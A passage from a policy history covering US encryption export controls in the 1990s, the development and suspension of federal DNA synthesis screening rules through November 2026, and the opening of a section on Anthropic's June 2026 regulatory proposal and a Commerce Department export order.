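The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise among all the parties. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could break any cipher it allowed to be exported. The council pointed out that, by this reasoning, no key length officials accepted could satisfy the critics. But critics of the 40-bit limit could calculate how long it would take to try every key without knowing the NSA's secrets.

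### From concession to ceiling

Even after the agreement, companies could apply to export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, and officials generally approved applications for banks and American-owned firms abroad. Products built only for banking or money transfers moved to the Commerce list regardless of key length. So officials could apply a finer test than key length, based on who would use the encryption and for what, and they did so where they thought strong encryption was worth the loss to intelligence.

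For other sales, only the 40-bit route was dependable. The NSA would discuss a design early but would not promise a license for a product that did not yet exist, so a company had to choose a key length before knowing whether officials would accept a longer one. Even easy cases went slowly. One company wanted to use its own strong encryption software to communicate with its foreign offices, and it was still waiting for permission more than a year after its government contacts told it to expect routine approval.

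The companies wanted to sell one product, so many built it to the export limit and sold that version at home too. Netscape, which made the best-known web browser at the time, sold Americans a boxed version that could use 128-bit keys. Its downloadable version used 40-bit keys because foreigners could also download it. Downloading was much more convenient, so far more Americans had the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the National Research Council expected that many would not bother. The export limit therefore weakened the encryption Americans used, even though the government had no rule against strong encryption inside the United States. The FBI told the council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home.

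Nobody was responsible for raising the key length limit, either. The law required officials to review items on the Commerce list periodically but not items on the Munitions List. The State Department had published the technical conditions in its own newsletter instead of the Federal Register, and it could change or keep them without public comment. Industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules, but the agency could refuse. Levine's bill, which had led the NSA to negotiate, did not become law.

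### What 40 bits were worth

A computer that tests a million keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in just under 13 days, and on average it will find the right one in half that time. There are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many 56-bit keys, so the same computer would need almost 2,300 years to try them all.

In 1995 a skilled amateur could test nearly a million keys a second. That summer Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to decrypt an order form sent to Netscape's online shop under an invented name and encrypted with the 40-bit version of RC4. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, he found the key in eight days, after trying a little more than half of the possible keys. The following January an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days,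 with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated what a brute-force key search would cost attackers with different budgets. The seven specialists, who included Ronald Rivest, the creator of RC4, wrote that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection". Someone with a $400 card carrying a programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, for about eight cents a key, and $10,000 worth of such chips would cut the time to 12 minutes. A 56-bit key would take the $10,000 attacker about a year and a half to find, but a company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find it in three hours.

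The group recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for new systems. The difference comes from a rule of thumb that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels out one bit of key length, which adds up to about 14 bits over 20 years. By the same rule, the export limit would have had to rise to 44 bits by the summer of 1998 to be as strong as it was in 1992. The group also noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

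The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that wanted looser controls, had supported the one-day meeting behind this work. It had a clear stake in the result, but anyone could check the arithmetic, and two years later someone tested the estimate for 56-bit keys.

Officials were still saying that they could not practically break DES. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes testimony to a Senate subcommittee that decrypting one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 personal computers more than four months, far beyond the FBI's means. The foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the government's policy, built a machine to rebut such claims. An ordinary personal computer controlled a large array of custom chips, which tested 88 billion keys a second. In July 1998 EFF announced that the machine had found a DES key in 56 hours. The previous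 record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. The machine had taken less than a year to build and had cost under $250,000.

By luck, the machine found the right key after trying only about a quarter of them. On average it would have needed 4.7 days, nearly 40 times longer than the 1996 estimate for an attacker with a similar budget. The specialists had therefore greatly overestimated what $300,000 would buy, but a cipher that a small nonprofit can break in less than a week is still a poor one for trade secrets. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the machine, working with computers around the world, found another 56-bit key in nearly 23 hours.

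| Searcher | Keys tested per second | Time to try every 40-bit key | Time to try every 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT student's computer, 1996 | 830,000 | 15 days | 2,750 years |
| $10,000 of programmable chips, 1996 estimate | 750 million | 24 minutes | 3 years |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | 88 billion | 12 seconds | 9.5 days |
| EFF's machine with computers worldwide, 1999 | 240 billion | 5 seconds | 3.5 days |

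The speeds in the table are not strictly comparable, because the student was attacking RC4 and EFF's machine could test only DES keys. RC4 takes longer to set up for each key, which Blaze and colleagues estimated makes its keys at most about eight bits stronger. Even with that allowance, a machine like EFF's would have tested every 40-bit key in less than an hour.

EFF published the complete design so that others could check it, but only in a printed book. Under the export controls, putting the same pages on the internet might have been a crime.

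### Clipper and the bargain of 1996

Key recovery offered officials a control that faster computers would not weaken. On April 16, 1993, the administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA had designed. The government would hold each device's master key in escrow and release it to law enforcement. The Clipper standard used 80-bit keys, twice the length that companies could freely export, so the government evidently did not think 40 bits was enough for good security.

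The administration reaffirmed the plan in February 1994, although security specialists disliked it. In testimony to Congress that May, Stephen Walker, president of Trusted Information Systems, criticized both the escrow program and what he called the government's "rigid control" of exports (Walker 1994). Matt Blaze, later the first author of the key-length recommendations, demonstrated weaknesses in the escrow system. Few private customers wanted a chip whose keys the government held.

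Officials next offered easier exports to companies that would build key recovery into their products. In August 1995 they proposed moving software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed". Vice President Al Gore announced a larger offer on October 1, 1996. The House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), a report on a bill to loosen the controls, quotes the announcement at length. Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery for up to two years if they promised to build and sell products with it. They had to submit a plan, and the government would renew their permission every six months if they met its milestones. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length.

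An executive order in November moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department issued the new rules on December 30. In 1992 the companies had accepted weak keys in exchange for easier exports. To get them now, they had to change their future products, and because most of them wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad, the change would affect domestic sales too.

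Industry split over the offer. IBM led the Key Recovery Alliance, a group of companies formed in October 1996 to develop the technology. They had a commercial reason to do so besides the export licenses, since customers may pay for a way to recover their files when keys are lost or employees leave without handing them over. But much of the computer industry, especially software companies, criticized the policy within months. Their best argument, recorded by the House Judiciary Committee, was that a 56-bit product is either safe to export or it isn't, whatever a company promises about its later products. That is hard to answer if the rule was meant to keep 56-bit encryption away from foreigners. Requiring the promises makes more sense if officials were using export licenses to spread key recovery.

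### The dispute over key recovery

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, made the fullest technical case against the plan. Governments said the police needed access to phone calls, messages and stored files at any hour, within two hours of asking and without the user's knowledge. To provide that, somebody has to keep one or more very sensitive keys secure for years but ready for immediate use. A thief who steals those keys, or an insider who misuses them, can read everything they protect without breaking any cipher. Abelson and colleagues argued that this risk follows from the requirements and so applies to every design, whether the system keeps its keys in one place or many, and whether or not it splits them among several agents.

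They also denied that key recovery for the police would serve businesses too. A company that loses the key to a stored file wants it back, but a trusted colleague can usually keep a copy. Nobody needs to recover the key to a phone call, since the callers can agree on a new one. Recovering a digital signature key is harmful, because if another person can obtain the key, the signature no longer proves who signed.

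The paper deliberately left out social and political questions, and it did not estimate how often a recovery system would fail. Its argument is strongest against a system that covers everybody's communications, which the government wanted, and weaker against a company keeping spare keys to its own files.

The law-enforcement argument began with wiretaps. If strong encryption became common without key recovery, the police could still get a court order and record a call, but they would not understand it, or not in time to stop a crime. The House Intelligence Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), a report on the same bill, made this argument at greatest length. Supporters of the bill called the problem narrow, since federal, state and local agencies conducted only about 1,100 wiretaps a year. The committee replied that those wiretaps had caught drug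 traffickers, kidnappers, terrorists and spies. The FBI, for example, had used court-authorized surveillance to stop a plot to bomb the United Nations and two New York tunnels while the conspirators were mixing the explosives.

That example shows that wiretaps are valuable, which few people disputed, but not that encryption had defeated one. The committee gave three examples that did involve encryption. Russian intelligence had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt files he passed to it, a terrorist arrested in Manila had encrypted files about a plot to blow up 11 American airliners, and a drug trafficker had used an encrypting telephone to frustrate a court-approved wiretap. Investigators clearly lost something only in the third case. The committee knew what the Manila files were about, which suggests that somebody had read them. Supporters and opponents of mandatory access both wanted the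 attorney general to start collecting data on cases in which encryption had obstructed the police, so Congress evidently had no good count of them. The committee's stronger argument was that encryption would in future be built into ordinary products, and criminals would have it without any effort.

### How a bill to loosen controls became a bill to impose them

The software companies' answer to the export rules was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, sponsored by Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia. The version that the House Judiciary Committee approved in May 1997 would have let companies export generally available software without a license. It would have affirmed that Americans could use and sell encryption of any strength, and barred federal and state laws that forced people to give their keys to a third party. It would also have made it a crime to use encryption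 to conceal evidence of a felony, with up to five years in prison for a first offense.

Industry openly supported the SAFE bill. A Microsoft lawyer testified for the Business Software Alliance, and Netscape's general counsel testified for two trade groups, including the Software Publishers Association, which had accepted the 40-bit limit five years earlier. In July the House International Relations Committee approved the bill unanimously. In *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997), the Computer and Communications Industry Association applauded the vote and the defeat of an amendment that would have weakened the bill.

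Because the bill touched on defense and intelligence, other committees could also rewrite it. The National Security Committee changed the export provisions so that the president would set the maximum strength of encryption that could be exported each year. The House Intelligence Committee also asked for the bill, and on September 11 it replaced the entire text by voice vote but kept the title. Its press release, *Intelligence Committee Offers Alternative Encryption Legislation to Address Security Concerns* (1997), described the result as an alternative.

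The new text set a prison term of up to five years for anyone who, after January 31, 2000, sold an encryption product that did not give authorized people immediate access to the readable data. The requirement applied to makers, distributors and importers, and to public network services that offered encryption. The access had to work without the knowledge or cooperation of the person under investigation. Americans could still legally use any encryption, including products they already owned.

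The committee did include safeguards. Investigators would need a court order, the court, not investigators, would keep a record of each access, and users would normally learn of the access within 90 days. The attorney general would have to prove in court that a product broke the rules, though the court would automatically halt sales when the suit was filed. Companies would also have gained much of what they wanted on exports, since products of any key length could be exported after a single review of no more than 30 days. But exported products, except some voice encryption, would also have to provide access, and companies could not challenge the government's export decisions in court.

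The companies had asked Congress to loosen a control on exports, and a committee responded with a control on domestic sales, which had never been controlled before. This went much further than Gore's offer, which companies could decline. Asking for legislation carries this risk because committee members can amend a bill in ways its sponsors did not intend.

After a last-minute lobbying campaign by industry and privacy groups, the House Commerce Committee rejected mandatory access and the new export limits. On September 24 it approved its own version of the bill by 44 votes to 6. The House Commerce Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) kept the ban on compulsory key escrow and the looser export rules. To help the police, it proposed a Justice Department center to develop ways of reading encrypted material, and it doubled the maximum prison terms for using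 encryption to hide a felony. The House now had incompatible versions of one bill and never held a floor vote on any of them, so industry avoided the domestic mandate but did not get export relief.

### The rules at the end of 1999

The administration relaxed its export limits on its own, one step at a time. In September 1998 it dropped the key recovery conditions for 56-bit products. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, companies could then export them almost anywhere after one technical review, but not to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Software companies had wanted this in 1992, when the government refused to allow exports of mass-market programs that used DES. The change came two months after EFF's machine broke a DES key in 56 hours.

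Officials also made it easier to send stronger products to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to insurers and to some other users. In September 1999 they promised to free most exports regardless of key length, but at the end of the year the regulations to do so were still in draft. An American company still needed a license to sell a 128-bit program without key recovery to an ordinary business in, say, Brazil.

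## How DNA screening was tied to federal funding and then suspended

Makers of custom DNA wanted the government to write a rule, unlike the software companies of the 1990s, which wanted one relaxed. The large makers began checking their orders voluntarily in the 2000s and spent years asking for a standard that their competitors would follow too. The first binding federal rule, which covered only buyers with federal research money, was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

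### Checking an order

A customer sends the sequence as text, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units. If the maker's software finds that the sequence closely resembles part of a dangerous organism's DNA or a gene for a toxin, someone with training in biology reviews the match and decides whether to fill the order, ask more questions or refuse. Many matches are harmless because dangerous organisms share many genes with safe ones.

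To check the customer, staff confirm that the laboratory exists, look for the buyer's name on government lists of prohibited customers, and, if the sequence is worrying, ask what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the sequence alone rarely shows whether an order is legitimate.

American officials have usually treated an organism as dangerous if it is on a government list. The main list names the "select agents", germs and toxins that nobody may possess or transfer without federal authorization. For foreign orders, DNA makers also consult the Commerce Control List, which BIS uses for export licenses.

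The computer comparison is cheap, but an expert's review is expensive, and reviewing a small order costs about as much as reviewing a large one. A $50 review, for example, would add 5% to the cost of a $1,000 order and 50% to that of a $100 order. Because DNA has become much cheaper to make, reviews have taken up a growing share of the price, as makers and others told the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2020. An honest customer receives the same DNA whether or not the maker checks the order, and so has little reason to pay more to a careful maker.

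In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe an early dispute over this cost. By 2009 a group of German makers had drafted a code under which human experts would review matches. Two of the largest makers, Germany's GeneArt and the United States' DNA2.0, then proposed a faster, cheaper but less thorough automatic check against a fixed list of worrying sequences. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the method was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. Public criticism can push a prominent firm to change, but it gives an obscure one little reason to, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 known makers worldwide in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

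### The smallpox law of 2004

By then Congress had already passed a law affecting DNA makers that was written without them. In December 2004, a section of an intelligence reform act made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without government permission. Penalties ranged from 25 years to life in prison, with fines of up to $2 million. The law defined the virus to include derivatives containing more than 85% of its gene sequence.

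Vaccinia, the live virus in smallpox vaccine, is a close relative of variola and arguably passes that test. DNA makers worried that they might unknowingly help commit a very serious felony by filling a vaccine researcher's order. Similarity is easy to measure, but a virus's danger depends on what its genes do. In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the federal government, recommended that Congress repeal the provision because it could cover harmless and useful viruses.

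Congress wrote the smallpox law without any request from DNA companies, which is a reason for caution about blaming industry requests for the blunt controls that follow them. The law also helped to produce a request. In the summer of 2006, seven companies formed a first consortium, partly to lobby for sensible, well-defined regulation before anything went wrong and to avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. This resembles the defensive motive in the economists' model of self-regulation, except that these firms also wanted regulation.

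### Fourteen years of voluntary rules

The first consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In November 2009 five companies, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. By their own estimate, they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009).

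Their Harmonized Screening Protocol had five parts: checking sequences, checking customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and obeying existing regulations. Members would compare the DNA sequence in every order, and the protein it encodes, with a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public database. A human expert would review each match and accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. Anyone ordering a regulated sequence would have to pass an independent identity check and explain the intended use. Members would keep records for eight years.

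Eight days after the consortium's launch, HHS published its own draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government develop and mandate common screening standards, but a group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator.

The draft applied to double-stranded DNA of at least 200 nucleotides and used a "best match" test, which flagged a stretch of DNA if it resembled a regulated organism or toxin more closely than it resembled anything else. Some commenters called the 200-nucleotide cutoff too short, and others called it arbitrary. The department agreed that it was arbitrary, and in the final guidance of October 2010 it recommended screening double-stranded DNA orders of any length. It kept 200 nucleotides as the size of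 the stretch that screening should be able to detect.

The department turned down several requests that would have made the makers' work easier or their checks more precise. It would not compile a list of approved customers because it thought maintaining one would be impractical. It would not supply a database of dangerous sequences beyond the regulated ones because nobody could yet draw up objective criteria for one. A National Academies report that August gave this position some support, finding it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

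Many makers were relieved to have a standard, but some complained that it was lower than the one the industry already followed. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research institute, found that most makers complied voluntarily.

The department finished revising the guidance in October 2023, after a 2018 attempt stalled. The new version covered RNA and single-stranded DNA and reduced the screening length from 200 nucleotides to 50. It also gave responsibilities to universities, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. HHS (2023) wanted screening to start with the regulated lists and extend, as knowledge improved, to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The guidance remained voluntary.

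### What the makers and biosecurity groups wanted

The DNA industry made its request piecemeal, in press releases, testimony, and comments on drafts, and the request changed over time. No DNA company published anything like Anthropic's framework, which lays out each provision in order.

At first, gene synthesis companies mostly asked for uniformity. At the launch of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, Nick Yan of GenScript said that "achieving real gains in biosecurity requires harmonization of screening and other practices" (*World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). Ralf Wagner, the head of GeneArt, hoped that it would encourage collaboration with governments and "promote internationally consistent approaches to safety and security in gene synthesis" (Bionity). The consortium later told a presidential bioethics commission that it supported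 final adoption of the federal guidance, a voluntary standard rather than a law, and that each member would follow it.

A 2021 Maryland bill would have required DNA makers to obtain certification, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules because state rules would form a patchwork and might conflict with federal policy. The sponsors withdrew the bill. The objection was consistent with what the makers had said about uniform rules, but an industry that wanted no rules might have made the same objection, since no federal bill was close to passing.

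Industry support for mandatory screening has been clearest in the last few years. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that the American biotechnology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed screening bills, and note that industries rarely favor requirements on themselves. They also warn that large manufacturers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might use the rules to protect their position.

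Makers also wanted practical help, because unclear cases were expensive to investigate and risky to decide alone. In response to HHS's questions in 2020, companies and other commenters asked for a government database of dangerous sequences with notes on what each one does. They said makers were applying the guidance inconsistently because no official list existed. They also asked for ways to clear trusted customers in advance, and for training, because few people had the expertise to judge a difficult match. The consortium's members had already worked with the FBI on a program for reporting suspicious orders.

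Biosecurity groups asked for much the same things, with more emphasis on checking the makers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called for outside assessors to test how well each company's screening works. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from a consortium of engineering biologists, recommended regular updates to the standards. According to Monrad and colleagues' *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of makers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while legitimate buyers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. In June 2026, heads of major AI laboratories joined life scientists and some of AI's critics in an open letter, reposted by HEAL Security, asking American lawmakers to make screening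 mandatory.

### The framework of 2024

On October 30, 2023, less than three weeks after HHS issued its revised guidance, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that included a section on synthetic DNA. The order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework, and told agencies that fund life science research to make compliance with it a condition of their grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, was to develop specifications with industry. The Department of Homeland Security was to devise stress tests.

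The White House office published the framework in April 2024 and a revised version that September. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers would be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. Those companies had to screen orders, verify that customers who wanted worrying sequences were legitimate, report suspicious purchases, and keep records for at least three years.

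A company qualified under the framework by stating that it complied. Molecular Assemblies, a DNA maker in California, posted a short statement on its website that it "self-attests to complying" (Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a public list of companies that had done so. NIST's specifications and the stress tests might have shown whether the statements were true, but the agencies had produced neither when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The framework remained in place for the moment, though Mehta and Hopkins say that losing the order put its standing in doubt. The change in AI policy would not have affected a separate DNA law, had Congress passed one.

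### Buyers with federal money

The framework placed its duties on buyers because presidents can set conditions on grants without a new law, whereas a duty on every maker would require Congress to pass one. The biosecurity advisory board had already recommended tying federal funding to buying from compliant makers in 2006. In 2015, the Venter Institute explained that this might work because federally funded laboratories buy so much DNA that makers would have a strong incentive to comply to keep them as customers.

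No official figure exists for how much of the market the funding condition covers. The law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so a maker that refused to screen would lose most of its home market. A maker that sells to customers with and without federal funding might well screen all of them to avoid running two systems. In the 1990s, the same preference for a single product left many Americans with weaker, export-grade encryption, but here it would push private buyers toward the stricter version.

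*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, and the rule did not cover that research. A maker that sold only to private customers could ignore the framework and save the cost of complying, so the rule narrowed the price advantage of careless firms without removing it. The rule also applied to buyers who were already supervised, since federally funded researchers work in institutions with biosafety committees and grant conditions. Private buyers may be equally responsible, but the government knows less about them.

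### Lengths and lists

The framework's first stage reused the 200-nucleotide window, although HHS had already reduced it to 50 in its voluntary guidance. Officials planned to switch to 50 on October 13, 2026, which gave makers time to adapt. A shorter window produces more matches, many of them false alarms that an expert has to review. The danger of a sequence depends on what it does in a living cell, so a shorter sequence can be more worrying than a long one.

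The lists had a similar defect. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in the first stage a sequence was of concern if its best match was a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. This rule can flag a harmless gene because it comes from a listed organism. Makers could exempt sequences that posed no known risk, but a sequence's function could not add it to the list. From October 2026, makers would also have had to try to detect harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

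Officials had better reasons for this list-based test than for the funding limit. The select agent and export lists already had legal force, and it would have been odd to restrict the DNA of an organism that anyone could legally buy. Companies using the same list would also get the same answer, and makers had asked for consistency. A test of function requires scientific agreement about which genes cause harm, and several commenters on HHS's 2022 draft found its broader definition ambiguous. The industry requested a government database to get both consistency and a test of function, with experts judging function once and every maker using the result.

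### The order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. He gave the White House science office 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace Biden's screening framework. Officials also had until November to propose how to extend screening to research without federal money. On its face, the order's requirements went beyond the framework's and included ways to enforce compliance.

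The order covered DNA screening but was mainly about "gain-of-function" research, which alters a germ in ways that can make it more contagious or harmful. According to PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal rules, agencies had to suspend any federally funded work of this kind that they considered dangerous, at least until a new policy was ready. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* adds that Trump gave the office 120 days to revise or replace a separate policy on risky pathogen research. Institutions had already prepared for that policy, which was due to take effect the day after the order.

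The suspension was crude because officials set aside the whole DNA rule to fix parts of it. The rule's known faults were that nobody verified DNA makers' statements that they screened and that private buyers were exempt. Officials could have corrected both while federally funded laboratories kept buying from companies that said they screened. The pause was partly justified, since universities would have wasted money building purchasing systems around requirements that were about to change. But that justification depends on the pause being short, and no provision restored the old rule if officials missed the deadline.

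Officials missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, people disagreed about whether any rule existed. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as having rescinded the framework, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as still in place until officials revised it. The government's notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the page would be updated. Some researchers thought that HHS's voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, while others thought the framework had replaced that guidance and then ceased to apply itself. Epstein and colleagues call the result a "*de facto* lacuna" in American policy.

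In late June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to the White House science office that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for an answer by July 17 (Ossoff, 2026). The government carried out the part of the order on pathogens first, issuing a new policy on risky research by early August. Even some scientists who favored tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Virus research lacked the wide support that screening had. No public evidence shows that the harder work on research policy delayed the screening framework, but the same small office was responsible for both.

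### The policy of November 2026

The replacement policy was issued on November 5, 2026, exactly eighteen months after Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years, the period the consortium chose in 2009.

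| Measure | Length that triggers screening | Sequences of concern | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Any length, able to detect 200 nucleotides | Those from regulated organisms and toxins | Nobody (voluntary) |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | 50 nucleotides | Regulated ones, plus others known to cause harm | Nobody (voluntary) |
| White House framework, 2024 | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Regulated ones, then others known to cause harm | Buyers with federal research money |
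| National policy, 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Those on a list that NIST will maintain | Buyers with federal research money |

This is much closer to what the makers requested, and it largely ends the old system of self-attestation. NIST will write the standards, maintain a list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers. Makers had been asking for an official list since at least 2010. HHS will publish the names of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the compliance-training company CITI Program.

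The penalties are heavier. A researcher who commits a violation can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. So a university might lose grants in one department because of a purchase in another. No company or group in the public record had asked for that.

Coverage has not changed. Under the policy, officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it has no way to make private buyers comply. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called verified screening real progress but was unsure that the agency would get the money for so much work in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will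 be fully in force in October 2027, about two and a half years after the first rule was due to start and a year after that rule's 50-nucleotide standard was due.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A screening rule for the whole American market would need an act of Congress. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want dangerous sequences. The Commerce Department would list those sequences, paying special attention to any that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Mehta and Hopkins call the act the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening.

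A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, covers the same subject. According to NTI, major American DNA makers have endorsed legislation that covers the entire market. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own screening bills. If those pass and Congress does nothing, DNA makers will face the patchwork of state rules that the Maryland Tech Council objected to.

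Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. It resembles the 2023 American guidance, with an added recommendation that makers ask customers for updated information every 18 months. A New Zealand bill on gene technology would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

The European Commission has gone furthest. Its proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever pays for the research. Member states would audit makers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Unless Congress acts before then, Europe will be first to have the universal rule that American makers have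 endorsed, and American makers that sell there will have to follow it.

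## How an emergency export order took two AI models offline in June 2026

Software and DNA companies had made their requests over years, in testimony, press releases and comments on drafts. Anthropic published its request all on June 10, 2026, in an essay by its chief executive and a policy framework. The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12.

### What Anthropic asked for

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in his essay that the company had feared that stricter rules, if written before anyone knew what the risks looked like, might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He decided it was no longer too early after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, proved exceptionally good at finding flaws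 in software. He took this as proof that frontier models had become tools of national strategic importance, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. A developer whose model took more than a set amount of computing to train would have to let a qualified outside body test it for the four risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Amodei thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, but he did not ask for them yet.

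Under the framework, the evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer whose models it tested. It would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risks correctly. To stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that officials rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

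Officials could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or did not give the evaluator enough time or access. They could also act if the evaluator or the developer found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The remedies ranged from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic was firmer about testing than about these powers. It offered the remedies, and the protections against their misuse, as options for legislators to combine, and suggested that they might begin with a lighter version.

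President Trump had chosen a voluntary scheme eight days before the essay appeared. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The clause against mandatory licensing applied only to this part of the order and did not change the export laws. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Trump had held back an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

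### Quarrels before the release

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later dispute over who could use Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to a limited group of organizations. The administration approved a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

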